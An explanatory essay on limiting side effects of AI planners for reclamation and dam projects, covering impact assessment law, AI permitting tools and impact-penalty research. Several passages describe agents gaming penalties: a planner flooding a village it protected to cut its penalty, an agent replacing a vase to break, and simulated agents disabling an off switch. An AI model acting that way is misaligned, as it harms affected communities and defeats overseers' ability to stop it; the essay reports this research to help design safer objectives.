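# Limiting the side effects of AI systems that plan large, irreversible construction projects

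## The planner, the project and the environmental assessment

Land reclamation turns sea into land, usually for farms, ports, airports or housing. Suppose a government has an AI system plan a reclamation project and scores its designs only on the area of land delivered and the cost. Neither measure accounts for the loss of a tidal flat, the stretch of mud or sand that the sea covers and uncovers with each tide, so the system has no reason to spare it. If the cheapest place to make land is on top of the flat, the highest-scoring design buries the flat, though the people who wrote the instructions may not have wanted that.

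A planner is an AI system that searches for the design or schedule that scores highest on an objective. Its users set the objective, which consists of a quantity to maximize, such as the value of the land minus the cost of building, and any conditions they attach. A side effect is any change the project causes that is not part of the objective. Side effects can be welcome, as when a new dike shelters a fishing harbour, and they can occur even when the planner works correctly. When the cheap options are the harmful ones, a more capable planner will do more damage than a less capable one because it finds those options more reliably. AI safety researchers have proposed several remedies, including impact penalties, which lower the planner's score in proportion to how far it moves the world from a reference state.

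Programmers can usually test software on a copy and restore an earlier version if something breaks, but engineers build a dam or a sea dike once, at full size, in the actual river or bay. *Planning with emission models reduces the carbon footprint of new reservoirs* (Janus, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes choices of this kind as often irreversible. The effects also continue for decades. A reservoir, for example, keeps giving off carbon dioxide and methane as flooded plants and material carried in by the river decay.

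A few projects can do most of the harm. Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022) traced how dams had fragmented the Amazon's river network in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*. The network lost less than 10 percent of its connectivity from 1914, when the first dam was built, to 2012. Then three very large dams on two tributaries increased its fragmentation by nearly 40 percent within a decade. About 30 million people in the basin rely on what the rivers provide, and few had any say in what the dams were for. Coastal works reach a comparable scale. The dike at Saemangeum in South Korea, about 33 kilometres long, cut off about 400 square kilometres of estuary.

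### Two ways of making land

The older method is to build a dike with sluice gates across the mouth of a bay or around a stretch of shallow water, then let the water out or pump it out. The new land often lies below sea level, so somebody has to maintain the dike and run the pumps for as long as people live or farm there. Because the dike keeps out the tide, it changes everything behind it at once, including the parts nobody meant to turn into land.

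The other method is to fill. Dredgers take sand from the seabed, sometimes from far away, and pump or dump it behind a rock wall or a bank until the surface stands above high water. The new ground then settles, often for years. Fill buries whatever lived underneath it, but water can keep moving around a filled island, more or less freely depending on the island's shape and position. Dredging also damages the area the sand comes from. Many projects combine the two methods, with a dike around the whole site and fill on the parts that will carry buildings.

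### How an environmental impact assessment works

An environmental impact assessment is a study that predicts a large project's effects before anyone approves it. Most countries require one by law. The United States introduced its requirement with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). The stages have different names in other countries but follow much the same order.

American agencies first screen a project to decide which of three levels of review it needs. A categorical exclusion covers kinds of action that do not normally do significant harm. An environmental assessment is for actions whose effects are probably minor or unknown. An environmental impact statement is the full study, and few projects require one. The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* reports that 91 percent of federal energy actions went through as exclusions.

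Scoping then settles which effects the study will examine, over what area and against which alternatives. This step is the most like writing a planner's objective, because an effect left out here probably won't be predicted, limited or monitored later. The choice of area can matter as much as the list of effects. Flecker and colleagues looked for the combinations of dams that hold back the least sediment for a given amount of power. When they considered only the Tapajós, an eastern tributary, 70 of its 144 proposed dams appeared in at least half of the best combinations. When they considered the whole Amazon basin, 142 of them did. The Tapajós carries little sediment compared with the rivers that come down from the Andes, so many of its dams that look harmful compared with others on the same river look nearly harmless compared with dams in the rest of the basin.

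The study then describes present conditions, including what lives in the bay, how the water moves and who fishes there. *DraftNEPABench*, a test of AI drafting by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, explains that this part of an American impact statement gives readers a baseline for judging the project's effects. Specialists then predict the effects of the proposal and of each alternative, including doing nothing. They estimate how large each effect will be and how long it will last, in numbers where they can.

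Somebody must then judge which predicted effects are significant. Measurement helps, but whether losing a tenth of a bay's feeding grounds is a lot remains a matter of judgment. Mitigation means changing the design, method or timing to avoid or reduce significant effects, or making up for them elsewhere. The last step, follow-up, takes place after approval and uses monitoring to compare the predicted effects with the actual ones.

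None of this stops a project by itself. Sameera Horawalavithana, a data scientist at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that under NEPA agencies must take a "hard look" at a project's impacts but need not reach any particular result. An agency may record that a dike will destroy a fishery and still approve it. The White House council that had issued government-wide regulations for these reviews finished removing them in January 2026, according to the Department of the Interior (2026), which noted the change when it updated its own procedures.

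### What AI does in planning and permitting now

AI comes closest to making decisions when it searches for sites. The Amazon basin has 158 dams in operation or under construction and another 351 proposed, which makes 2⁵⁰⁹ possible combinations, or roughly 10¹⁵³. Flecker and colleagues wrote an algorithm that approximates the Pareto-optimal combinations for power output and five environmental criteria (river flow, connectivity, sediment, fish diversity and greenhouse gases). A combination is Pareto-optimal if no other does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. In 2019, *Reducing greenhouse gas emissions of Amazon hydropower with strategic dam planning* had solved a simpler version in under ten minutes, using only the proposed dams and trading off only power and emissions.

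When connectivity was the algorithm's only environmental criterion, the best plans included many dams high in the Andes, where a dam is far from the river's mouth and so cuts off little of the network. But the Andean rivers carry most of the nutrient-rich sediment that feeds the floodplains downstream. A plan for 80 gigawatts that was optimal for connectivity would trap far more sediment than one that took sediment into account. About 60 percent of the proposed dams always appeared in the best plans for some criteria and never in the best plans for others. This matters for the tidal flat because adding an environmental term to the score protects what the term measures but can shift the damage to something else.

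One alternative is to leave the score unchanged and rule out some outcomes. *Sustainable Hydropower Planning in Gabon* (2022) did this with an optimizer that picked dams for revenue in all three of its runs. The first run chose 27 projects with a capacity of 3,927 megawatts, about five times what the country had. The second assumed a low electricity price and kept only ten. The third used the same low price but had to leave at least 12,000 kilometres of river flowing freely, and its plan left the whole Ivindo sub-basin intact. The 12,000 kilometres is a fixed, measured limit that a plan must respect whatever the benefit of exceeding it.

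Either approach needs a numerical estimate of the side effect, and how people calculate it can determine which valley is flooded. Janus and colleagues planned hydropower for Myanmar using five criteria, one of them greenhouse gas emissions. They estimated emissions twice, once with a detailed model of each reservoir and once with standard factors for each climate zone. For high power targets, switching from the detailed model to the standard factors changed the preferred dam sites from the N Mai River to the Shweli, although the other four criteria had not changed. The study also found that the reservoirs of Myanmar's existing hydropower dams emit about 52 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. A different choice of dams could have produced the same electricity at 3 grams, with 239 square kilometres less forest and farmland under water. Because the dams are already built, Myanmar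 can no longer achieve most of those reductions.

Protecting the environment can add little to a project's cost if the planner's search accounts for it from the start. A study of African dams, described in Carnegie Science's *Planning African hydropower to balance energy needs, climate impacts, and ecosystem health*, found that planners could at least halve reservoir emissions and river fragmentation with a negligible effect on electricity prices and total costs. The study was about choosing among many sites, and a port that has to go in one particular bay may not have such cheap alternatives.

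AI's other jobs in this field are mostly paperwork. In engineering design, *DrafterBench* (2025) tests AI agents on 1,920 tasks in revising civil engineering drawings, such as correcting the text, tables and lines on a plan, and describes this work as monotonous and low-tech. AI use has gone further in environmental review, at least in the United States, because the government has collected its old reviews in a form that AI tools can use. *NEPATEC v2.0* (Munikoti, Nally and colleagues, 2025) contains about 120,000 documents from 60,000 projects and more than 60 agencies. The next release, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *National Environmental Policy Act Text Corpus (NEPATEC3.0)*, holds 188,330 files from 81,347 projects. Its summary fields for an impact statement include the predicted consequences and the mitigation measures, but no field records what anyone measured after construction.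 An AI tool can learn from these summaries how agencies write predictions, but little about which predictions came true.

Acharya and colleagues measured how well AI agents write sections of environmental impact statements. Nineteen specialists turned sections of published statements into 102 tasks, each with source documents, instructions and a marking scheme from 1 to 5, on which a 3 means partly correct. The agents had to find the facts and write the section, and AI models marked the results. The best agent, Claude Code running a 2025 model, averaged 4.54 for clarity and 3.47 for accuracy, and the other two also scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. Human specialists also ranked Claude Code first when they marked the agents' best drafts on 25 of the tasks. Stronger models have been released since, so today's systems would probably score higher. The gap between clarity and accuracy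 is the main concern, because a hurried reviewer notices bad prose sooner than a wrong figure.

OpenAI (2026), a partner in the study, puts the time saved at one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15 percent of drafting time. It also warns that a model may not flag incomplete or outdated source material without explicit instructions. This is a serious weakness for identifying side effects, because if no survey counted the shorebirds, the draft will omit them and still seem complete.

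OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks. A 15 percent saving on drafting will not shorten them that much, and drafting may not be the main expense. Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that most of the cost of the American permitting system comes from what agencies and developers do to protect themselves against losing in court.

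Agencies are buying AI tools regardless. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports $14 million in spending across three agencies. About half goes to the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for filling in American waters, for a system that connects the steps of a review and automates the routine ones. A smaller sum pays for a tool at the telecommunications agency that helps staff choose between an environmental assessment and a full impact statement. Emily Domenech, who oversees the funding, says that the tools replace mundane work such as copying from one spreadsheet to another, and that staff still do the reviewing. That seems a fair description of most of the tools, but not of the one that helps choose the level of study. That choice is the screening step, and if a busy official accepts a wrong suggestion there, nobody looks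 at the project closely.

Domenech does not expect more lawsuits, since people still authorize the permits. But some former officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which AI had a part, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and it is generally not possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. The officials' warning is about rulemaking, where agencies use AI to sort public comments. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* describes a similar risk for individual projects, where the material behind a decision may contain errors and opponents may use an agency's reliance on AI against it. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, discusses the same issue in relation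 to the hard look that courts expect. A human signature shows who made the decision, but a judge may still ask whether the reasons in the file are true.

*Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes a tool for sorting public comments on environmental reviews. Its developers chose to limit it to processing text and keep it out of decisions, partly because a misread comment could lead to a lawsuit or damage public trust in the agency.

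In all of these cases, a person takes the formal decision. The drafting tools write text and the screening tool gives advice, but the role of the siting algorithms is harder to classify. In Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022), Carla Gomes, who co-wrote the Amazon study, calls the AI an initial filter that cannot replace field work with traditional communities. Janus and colleagues likewise want emission models to be one line of evidence among many. Both views are sensible, but for a target of 80 gigawatts the Amazon algorithm cut an astronomical number of combinations to about 30. Officials who choose among those 30 still have a real choice, because the plans differ a great deal in what they damage. But the five criteria shaped the list, and may have excluded a plan that would have spared something they don't cover.

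### The bay example

The bay example and its numbers are invented. A government wants new land in a shallow bay. The bay has a fishery, its water exchanges with the open sea on every tide, and migrating shorebirds feed on its mudflats. The government can build a closed dike, a dike with wide openings that let the tide through, or an island of fill offshore, or it can build nothing. Net benefit is the value of the land minus the cost of building it, in arbitrary units. The other columns give the share of today's level that remains once the project is finished.

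| Option | Net benefit | Fishery | Water exchange | Shorebird feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed dike | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dike with wide openings | 80 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Offshore island | 60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A planner that maximizes only net benefit picks the closed dike. The bay loses 80 percent of its fishery, 90 percent of its water exchange and 90 percent of its shorebird feeding. The planner would pick the same design if the last three columns were all zero, or if the closed dike were ahead by one point instead of 20.

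Wide openings reduce the project's benefit by 20 points and preserve another half of the bay's fishery, another half of its water exchange and another 0.4 of its shorebird feeding. Choosing the island instead reduces the benefit by 20 more points but adds less protection, preserving a further 0.2 of the fishery and 0.3 of each of the others. Giving up the project loses the remaining 60 points and preserves the last tenth or two of each. Many people would choose one of the middle options, though a family that lives off the fishery might not.

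Each option with a higher benefit leaves less of everything else, so all four are Pareto-optimal, and further searching won't determine which to choose. Somebody has to decide what the fishery is worth, or set a minimum for how much of it must remain. The example is also simpler than any real project in two ways. Its shares are certain, whereas a real assessment would have to predict them. Its three environmental columns also look complete, but they omit life on the seabed outside the bay, where dredgers would have to get sand for the island.

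## What counts as a side effect, and compared with what

The bay example measures every loss against today's level, which assumes that the bay would stay the same if nobody built anything. But bays fill with silt, warm up, and gain or lose fish for reasons unrelated to any dike. Penalizing a planner for the changes it causes therefore requires separating them from changes that would have happened anyway.

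### Effects, costs and accepted harms

In the bay, the new land is an intended effect because it is part of the objective. The money spent on rock and dredging is a cost, which the planner's score already includes. The decline of the fishery is a side effect, whether or not anyone minds. If a minister reads the forecast, decides that the land is worth the loss and approves the project, the decline becomes a knowingly accepted harm. It is still a side effect, because the objective has not changed, and it should still be counted. The minister has accepted a loss only as large as the forecast, perhaps 30 percent of the fishery.

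Some research on software agents uses a different definition. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which introduces 201 test tasks for AI agents that can alter shared records, counts as collateral damage only changes the user did not authorize. Under that definition, the minister's signature would mean that the fishery doesn't count. The definition usefully requires whoever writes a task to state exactly what is permitted, including which object the agent may edit and which fields may change.

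Some tasks can't be done without irreversible loss. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette with one that breaks a vase it could have walked around, because the vase was on its shortest path. Similarly, building an island from fill always buries some seabed, but it needn't bury a tidal flat if another site is available. A ban on all irreversible change would rule out making the omelette, so Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. Whether a loss is avoidable also depends on how the task is worded, since "make land" allows more sites than "make land in this bay".

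A large change need not be a bad one. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of oxygen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the usual reason for penalizing change anyway, which is that disruption is probably harmful on average because the present state of things may reflect what people want. Nobody arranged a wild bay to suit people, but in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that people can also adapt to their surroundings, as they did when they evolved to need the amount of oxygen in the air.

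### Comparing with the starting state

Krakovna and colleagues write *s*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t* and *s*′ₜ for the baseline state they compare it with. The simplest baseline is *s*′ₜ = *s*₀, the world on the day the system started work. It has the practical advantage that surveyors can measure it.

The world changes even when an agent does nothing, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that an agent penalised for all change would also resist natural changes and the actions of others. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and they tested for it in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. The customer eating the sushi would be irreversible, so an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state took the dish off the belt, although it could have reached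 the goal just as quickly without touching it.

Suppose that a river is filling the inner part of a bay with mud, which will become salt marsh in 40 years. A planner that is penalized for every departure from today's depth has a reason to dredge the inner bay each year or dam the river, which would prevent the marsh from forming. If the planner can do nothing about the silt, the penalty is mostly harmless, because it is the same for every design and doesn't change their ranking. But a planner that controls dredgers and sluices can interfere with the silt.

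### Comparing with a world in which the system never acted

The inaction baseline, *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state the world would have reached by time *t* if the system had done nothing from the start. The silt now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, as do the things other people would have done. Marklund and colleagues use a baseline like this as the line between benefit and harm, and show in a toy model how much value a baseline fixed at the starting state can leave out. In the model, the state of the world is a point on a grid, and people move it towards a spot they like. With no AI system, the future is worth about 7.8 units, of which 4.1 comes from the present state and 3.7 from improvements that people would have gone on to make. The researchers chose the model's settings for illustration, so the proportion means little outside it.

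"Never acted" can mean that nobody ever switched the system on, or that it was on but stayed idle. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ because a system's mere presence may change things. For a port project, the difference could be large if fishers sell their boats as soon as the government announces a plan.

The inaction baseline can also lead to offsetting, in which the system undoes the good that its task did. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns its reward for taking the vase off, then puts it back on the belt. It does this because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline.

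The same problem can arise at full scale with a rising sea. Suppose a village will be under water by 2060 unless somebody builds a dike. A planner builds one and collects its reward on completion. In the baseline world the village has flooded, so each dry year adds to the penalty, and the planner can reduce it by opening the sluices and letting the village flood. This can happen only if the reward stops at completion, the penalty continues, and the planner still controls the sluices. The designer's mistake was to reward building the dike but not keeping the village dry. Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers can list every consequence that made a task worth doing. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a planner can also satisfy the same penalty by never pursuing the objective at all.

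Undoing a change is sometimes desirable. A builder should remove the temporary haul road, and some projects dredge elsewhere in a strait to compensate for the flow they block. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the system reverse changes that were only a means to the goal, but not the effects of reaching it. This rule requires a causal map of the project, and they leave open how to apply it to tasks with no clear finish. An alternative is to keep giving the reward for as long as the task stays done. They object that a reward large enough to keep the sluices shut may also be large enough to outweigh the damage done by keeping them shut.

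### Comparing with a world in which the system stops now

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, which is the state the world would be in if the system had skipped only its latest action. Comparing the actual state with this baseline after each action cancels out natural change. The system receives each action's penalty once, at the same time as its reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the job later. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, this baseline removed both interference and offsetting when paired with a suitable measure of change.

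Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step misses effects that arrive late. For example, the rock wall around an island might cut off the sand that feeds a beach ten kilometres away. When the planner places the last rock, the beach looks the same as it would have without that rock. Fifteen years later the beach has gone, but by then the wall is part of the baseline for every new action, so the penalty never counts the loss of the beach.

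The remedy is to simulate the future with and without the latest action, keeping the system idle in both simulations, and compare the two. The 2019 paper compared them at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment, with weights that shrink by a factor γ at each step. A permanent loss that begins *k* steps from now then counts γᵏ times as much as one that begins at once. With yearly steps and γ = 0.95, a beach that disappears for good in 50 years counts for about 8 percent of one that disappears today. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 60 percent. Whoever sets γ is therefore deciding how much losses to the next generation matter, and may not realize it. Whatever the value of γ, the comparison can't detect the loss of a beach if the simulation doesn't model sand.

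Simulating an idle system also causes problems. Lindner and colleagues compare it to judging a jump as if the jumper will do nothing about landing. Suppose a planner has to demolish an old sea wall before it can build a better one in the same place. In the simulation, the wall is gone, nothing replaces it and the area floods, so the planner is penalized for a flood it was never going to allow. With a temporary dam, the planner is penalized at the outset for all the damage the dam would do if it stood forever, and removing the dam later doesn't reduce that penalty. If removal costs money, the planner leaves the dam in place.

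Stopping isn't always safe either, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of a system driving a car on a highway. Similarly, if a planner runs the pumps that keep land below sea level dry, "doing nothing" means letting the water in. The baseline has to be a sensible default, such as keeping the pumps on and building nothing more, and experts have to work it out for each site.

### Who decides what would have happened anyway

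Environmental assessments already use two of these baselines. The description of present conditions corresponds to the starting state, and the "no action" alternative corresponds roughly to the inaction baseline. Assessors can't survey the "no action" alternative because it is a forecast of the area without the project, so they have to predict it.

The size of a side effect also depends on the forecast of what would happen without the project, and so on who writes it. Suppose that in the bay example the fishery would fall to 0.8 of today's level even if nothing were built, and the figures for the three designs stay the same. The dike with wide openings keeps 0.7, so the loss attributed to it drops from 0.3 to 0.1. If the forecast without a dike is 0.6, the same dike counts as an improvement. A developer therefore gains from a forecast of steep decline, and an opponent from a forecast of little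 or no decline. Once the dike is built, nobody can test either forecast directly, because the bay without it can't be observed. Monitoring a nearby bay helps to the extent that the two are similar.

An AI planner adds the risk that the same system both predicts the baseline and is scored on staying close to it. It seems wiser to have people with no stake in the project settle the forecast before the search for designs begins. They also have to choose how detailed it is. Sandbanks shift unpredictably, so a forecast that gave the position of each one would make almost any action appear to have a large impact. Lindner and colleagues discuss avoiding this by using coarser measures (here, the total area of flats) or by comparing probabilities instead of single predicted histories.

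### Where an assessment stops

A forecast also needs a limit on which effects it covers. New land brings factories, ships and sewage, and people other than the builder are responsible for most of these. In May 2025, the US Supreme Court considered how far a study must trace such effects, in a case about a railway.

Seven counties in Utah wanted 88 miles of track to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin with the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new lines, studied how the track would affect wetlands, wildlife and land use. It noted the extra drilling in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast but did not fully analyse them. An appeals court threw out the Board's approval, holding that those effects were reasonably foreseeable and that the study should have covered them fully.

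The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of the eight in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). His main argument was that the law's text concerns the "proposed action", and that a separate project breaks the chain of causation even when it is foreseeable. The Board also had no power over wells or refineries. Kavanaugh added that intrusive judges had frightened agencies into writing ever longer studies, and that the country got fewer and more expensive railways, wind turbines and houses as a result.

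In the United States, an environmental assessment can cover effects far from the site, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream, and effects that appear years later. The agency may leave out others, such as those of a housing estate that someone might one day build beside a new highway. Courts should defer to agencies on where to draw the line, especially on scientific predictions. That presumably includes predictions of what would happen without the project, so the agency largely decides the baseline for measuring side effects.

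Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds, and her opinion criticizes the majority for relying so much on policy. Railways must carry whatever cargo customers reasonably ask them to, so in her view the Board could not have refused the line because of what others would do with the oil. Under this rule, an agency need not study harms it has no power to prevent, so the more power it has, the more it must study.

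The case for a wider scope rests on the railway's purpose. One Board member, who voted against approval, thought the Board could refuse the line because it was meant entirely to get more oil out of the ground. The Board itself estimated that the added oil could produce between 0.04 and 0.1 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and Sotomayor noted that Ireland's share is about 0.1 percent. Still, the outcome surprised few people. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* points out that environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen cases the Court has decided under this law.

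Kavanaugh distinguishes what an agency should do as good policy from what a court may order it to do, so the ruling does not settle what belongs in a planner's objective. For reclamation, Sotomayor's reasoning may even support counting the effects of what is later built, because a government that makes land can usually decide who builds on it, whereas the Board had no such control over the oil. The planner's score also includes the value of the land, which comes from the factories and houses that will stand there. Counting what they earn but not what they discharge overstates the project's net benefit.

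The argument about speculation is harder to answer because nobody knows which factories will open in year 20. One workable rule would be to count the harms of the uses the government assumed when it valued the land. When a dike traps pollution from upstream farms in a bay, as happened at Saemangeum, the trapping is an effect of the project, even though the farms produced the pollution.

### Protected lists, and asking people instead

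A list of what the planner must not damage may be incomplete, even once the baseline and the boundary are in place. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* argues that designers cannot assume they are able to specify every relevant constraint. One reason is that they don't know everything about the bay. Marklund and colleagues describe another, which they call specification uncertainty. A person who knows exactly what they want still needs time to write it down, and until then does not know what the finished text will contain. The planner's model may also be incomplete. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, unaware that this matters.

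In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change and those it has not been told about. It leaves the unknown features alone until a person gives permission. Asking about all of them would exhaust the person, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plan. In their example, a robot has to reach a switch in a building full of carpets, boxes and doors. It never asks about a box that no best route would touch under any possible set of answers.

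If the agent can ask only once, about a few features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. A question's worst-case regret is the largest amount by which some other question could have turned out better. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets. Their method chose questions as good as an exhaustive search did, with much less computation. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was greatest when many carpets mattered and the agent could ask about only a few.

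That version assumes the agent already has one acceptable plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. Its robot asks which features it may change until it finds a safe plan or proves that there is none. In one example, the robot has two routes. Both change feature A, one also changes B, and the other also changes C. The chance of permission is 0.5 for A and 0.6 each for B and C. If the robot asks about A first, it has a 0.5 chance of hearing no, and it can then stop because both routes change A. Otherwise it asks about B, and about C only if B is forbidden, which makes 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions on average. Starting with B, which is more likely to be permitted, takes 2.24. A reclamation planner should likewise ask early about anything that every design would damage, although a developer may prefer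 to raise it last.

The method assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will change, but nobody knows this about a bay. Someone must also list the features in terms that the person answering the planner's questions understands. If seabed life outside the bay is not on the list, the planner cannot ask about it. Only one person answers, but the fishers, shipping companies and farmers around a real bay would give different answers. Language-model agents may not ask at all unless someone trains them to. In the experiments in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions of a small agent learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

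The bay example shows another limit of asking only whether something may change. All three designs reduce the fishery, the water exchange and the shorebird feeding, so the project ends if the person refuses any one of these changes. If the person permits all three, the planner may build the closed dike and reduce the fishery by 80 percent, because nobody asked how much it could change. Zhang and colleagues recognize that a user might allow a change only within a certain range, or only if something else stays unchanged. The planner then has to consider many more combinations of answers, in the worst case as many as there are possible states of the world.

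## Penalties on impact: how they are computed and where they fail

Unlike a yes-or-no permission, an impact penalty depends on the size of the change, so losing 80 percent of a fishery costs the planner more than losing 30 percent. Krakovna and colleagues write the general form as:

score = *r* − β · *d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ)

Here *r* is the score for the task itself, such as the net benefit of new land. The deviation *d* measures how far the actual state of the world, *s*ₜ, is from the baseline state, *s*′ₜ. The penalty weight β (λ in some papers) is the number of points subtracted for each unit of deviation. If β is 0, the planner ignores side effects, and if β is high enough, the planner does nothing. After choosing a baseline, designers still have to define *d* and set β.

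### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It depends on the reachability of one state, *y*, from another, *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps it takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over whatever is left to chance, and "max" means that the system takes the best route available. The discount γᵣ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. It is separate from the γ that shrinks the weight of later losses. Suppose that γᵣ is 0.99, each step is a month, and a haul road takes two years to remove. The old state then has a reachability of 0.99²⁴, or about 0.79. If there is no way back, the reachability is 0. With γᵣ = 1, it is just the probability of ever getting back, however long that takes. The penalty is what is missing:

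unreachability = 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ)

The haul road scores 0.21 and a buried tidal flat scores 1. Burying ten flats also scores 1, because 1 is the maximum. Once a task includes one irreversible step, further damage doesn't increase the penalty. All three designs in the bay example are irreversible, so each would score 1 and they would differ only in net benefit. The planner would pick the closed dike at any weight below 100 and build nothing at any weight above 100, so it would never pick either of the milder designs.

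Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. It counts all the states that a change has put out of reach:

relative reachability = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

*S* is the set of all possible states and |*S*| is the number of them. For each state *s*, the formula takes its reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the actual state. Taking the maximum of this difference and 0 counts losses in reachability and ignores gains. Dividing the sum by |*S*| gives the average loss.

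As a toy example, suppose a bay has a fishery, a tidal flat and a channel, each of which is either intact or destroyed for good. All 2³ = 8 possible states are reachable from the intact bay. Destroying one feature leaves four states within reach, so with γᵣ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. Destroying two raises it to 0.75, and destroying all three to 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but the third loss adds only a quarter as much as the first. That seems backwards for a bay, where the last tidal flat is probably worth more than one of many. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

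Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with goals. Designers choose some auxiliary goals, which the system doesn't have to pursue, and penalize any change in how well it could pursue them:

change in attainable utility = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*V*ᵢ(*s*′ₜ) − *V*ᵢ(*s*ₜ)|

There are *n* auxiliary goals, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the highest total score the system could get on goal *i* from state *s*, with later points counting for less. The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) divides by the total the system could attain across all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, instead of by *n*. This keeps the penalty from depending on the arbitrary units of each goal, and makes it 1 when an action leaves the system unable to score on any of them.

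Some impact penalties count gains in what a system can do, as well as losses, because people may need to stop it. A system that hides from its operators or disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage either action. In a simulation by Krakovna and colleagues that included an off switch, systems using the inaction baseline disabled the switch when penalized only for losses, but left it alone when penalized for any change. Penalizing gains also discourages improvements, however. If the system running Lindner and colleagues' imagined chemical plant discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide, it would have a reason not to use it.

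The future-tasks method gives a reward instead of a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The system earns extra points for leaving such tasks possible:

extra reward = β · *D* · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · E[γ^max(*N*ᵢ, *N*′ᵢ)]

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be task *i*, and the researchers made every task equally likely. *N*ᵢ is the number of steps task *i* would take from the actual state, and *N*′ᵢ is the number from the baseline state. Because the formula uses the larger of the two, the system earns nothing for making a task easier than it would be from the baseline state, which removes the reason to interfere. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The weight β now sets how much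 future tasks matter compared with the current one.

In a deterministic environment, the future-tasks method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If a task would take *m* steps from the baseline and *n* from the actual state, relative reachability penalizes the system by γᵐ − min(γᵐ, γⁿ). The system can't affect the first term, and the second is what the future-tasks method rewards. However, the baseline in the 2020 paper starts at the beginning of the task rather than at the latest step. An agent that opens a door on its way to the shops then has a reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase.

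### Tests in small simulated worlds

The first experiments used gridworlds, simulated floors of a few dozen squares. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside and leaves it movable. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracted 1 for each move. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and they repeated each test 20 times. They scaled the results so that 0 meant the box ended up in the corner and 1 meant the best possible behaviour.

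The agent with no penalty scored 0. The agent with the unreachability penalty also scored 0 with every baseline, because both routes make the exact starting position unreachable and so receive the same penalty. Agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant test and 0.98 in the conveyor-belt vase test, so those two tests mostly detect harm that a badly designed penalty introduces.

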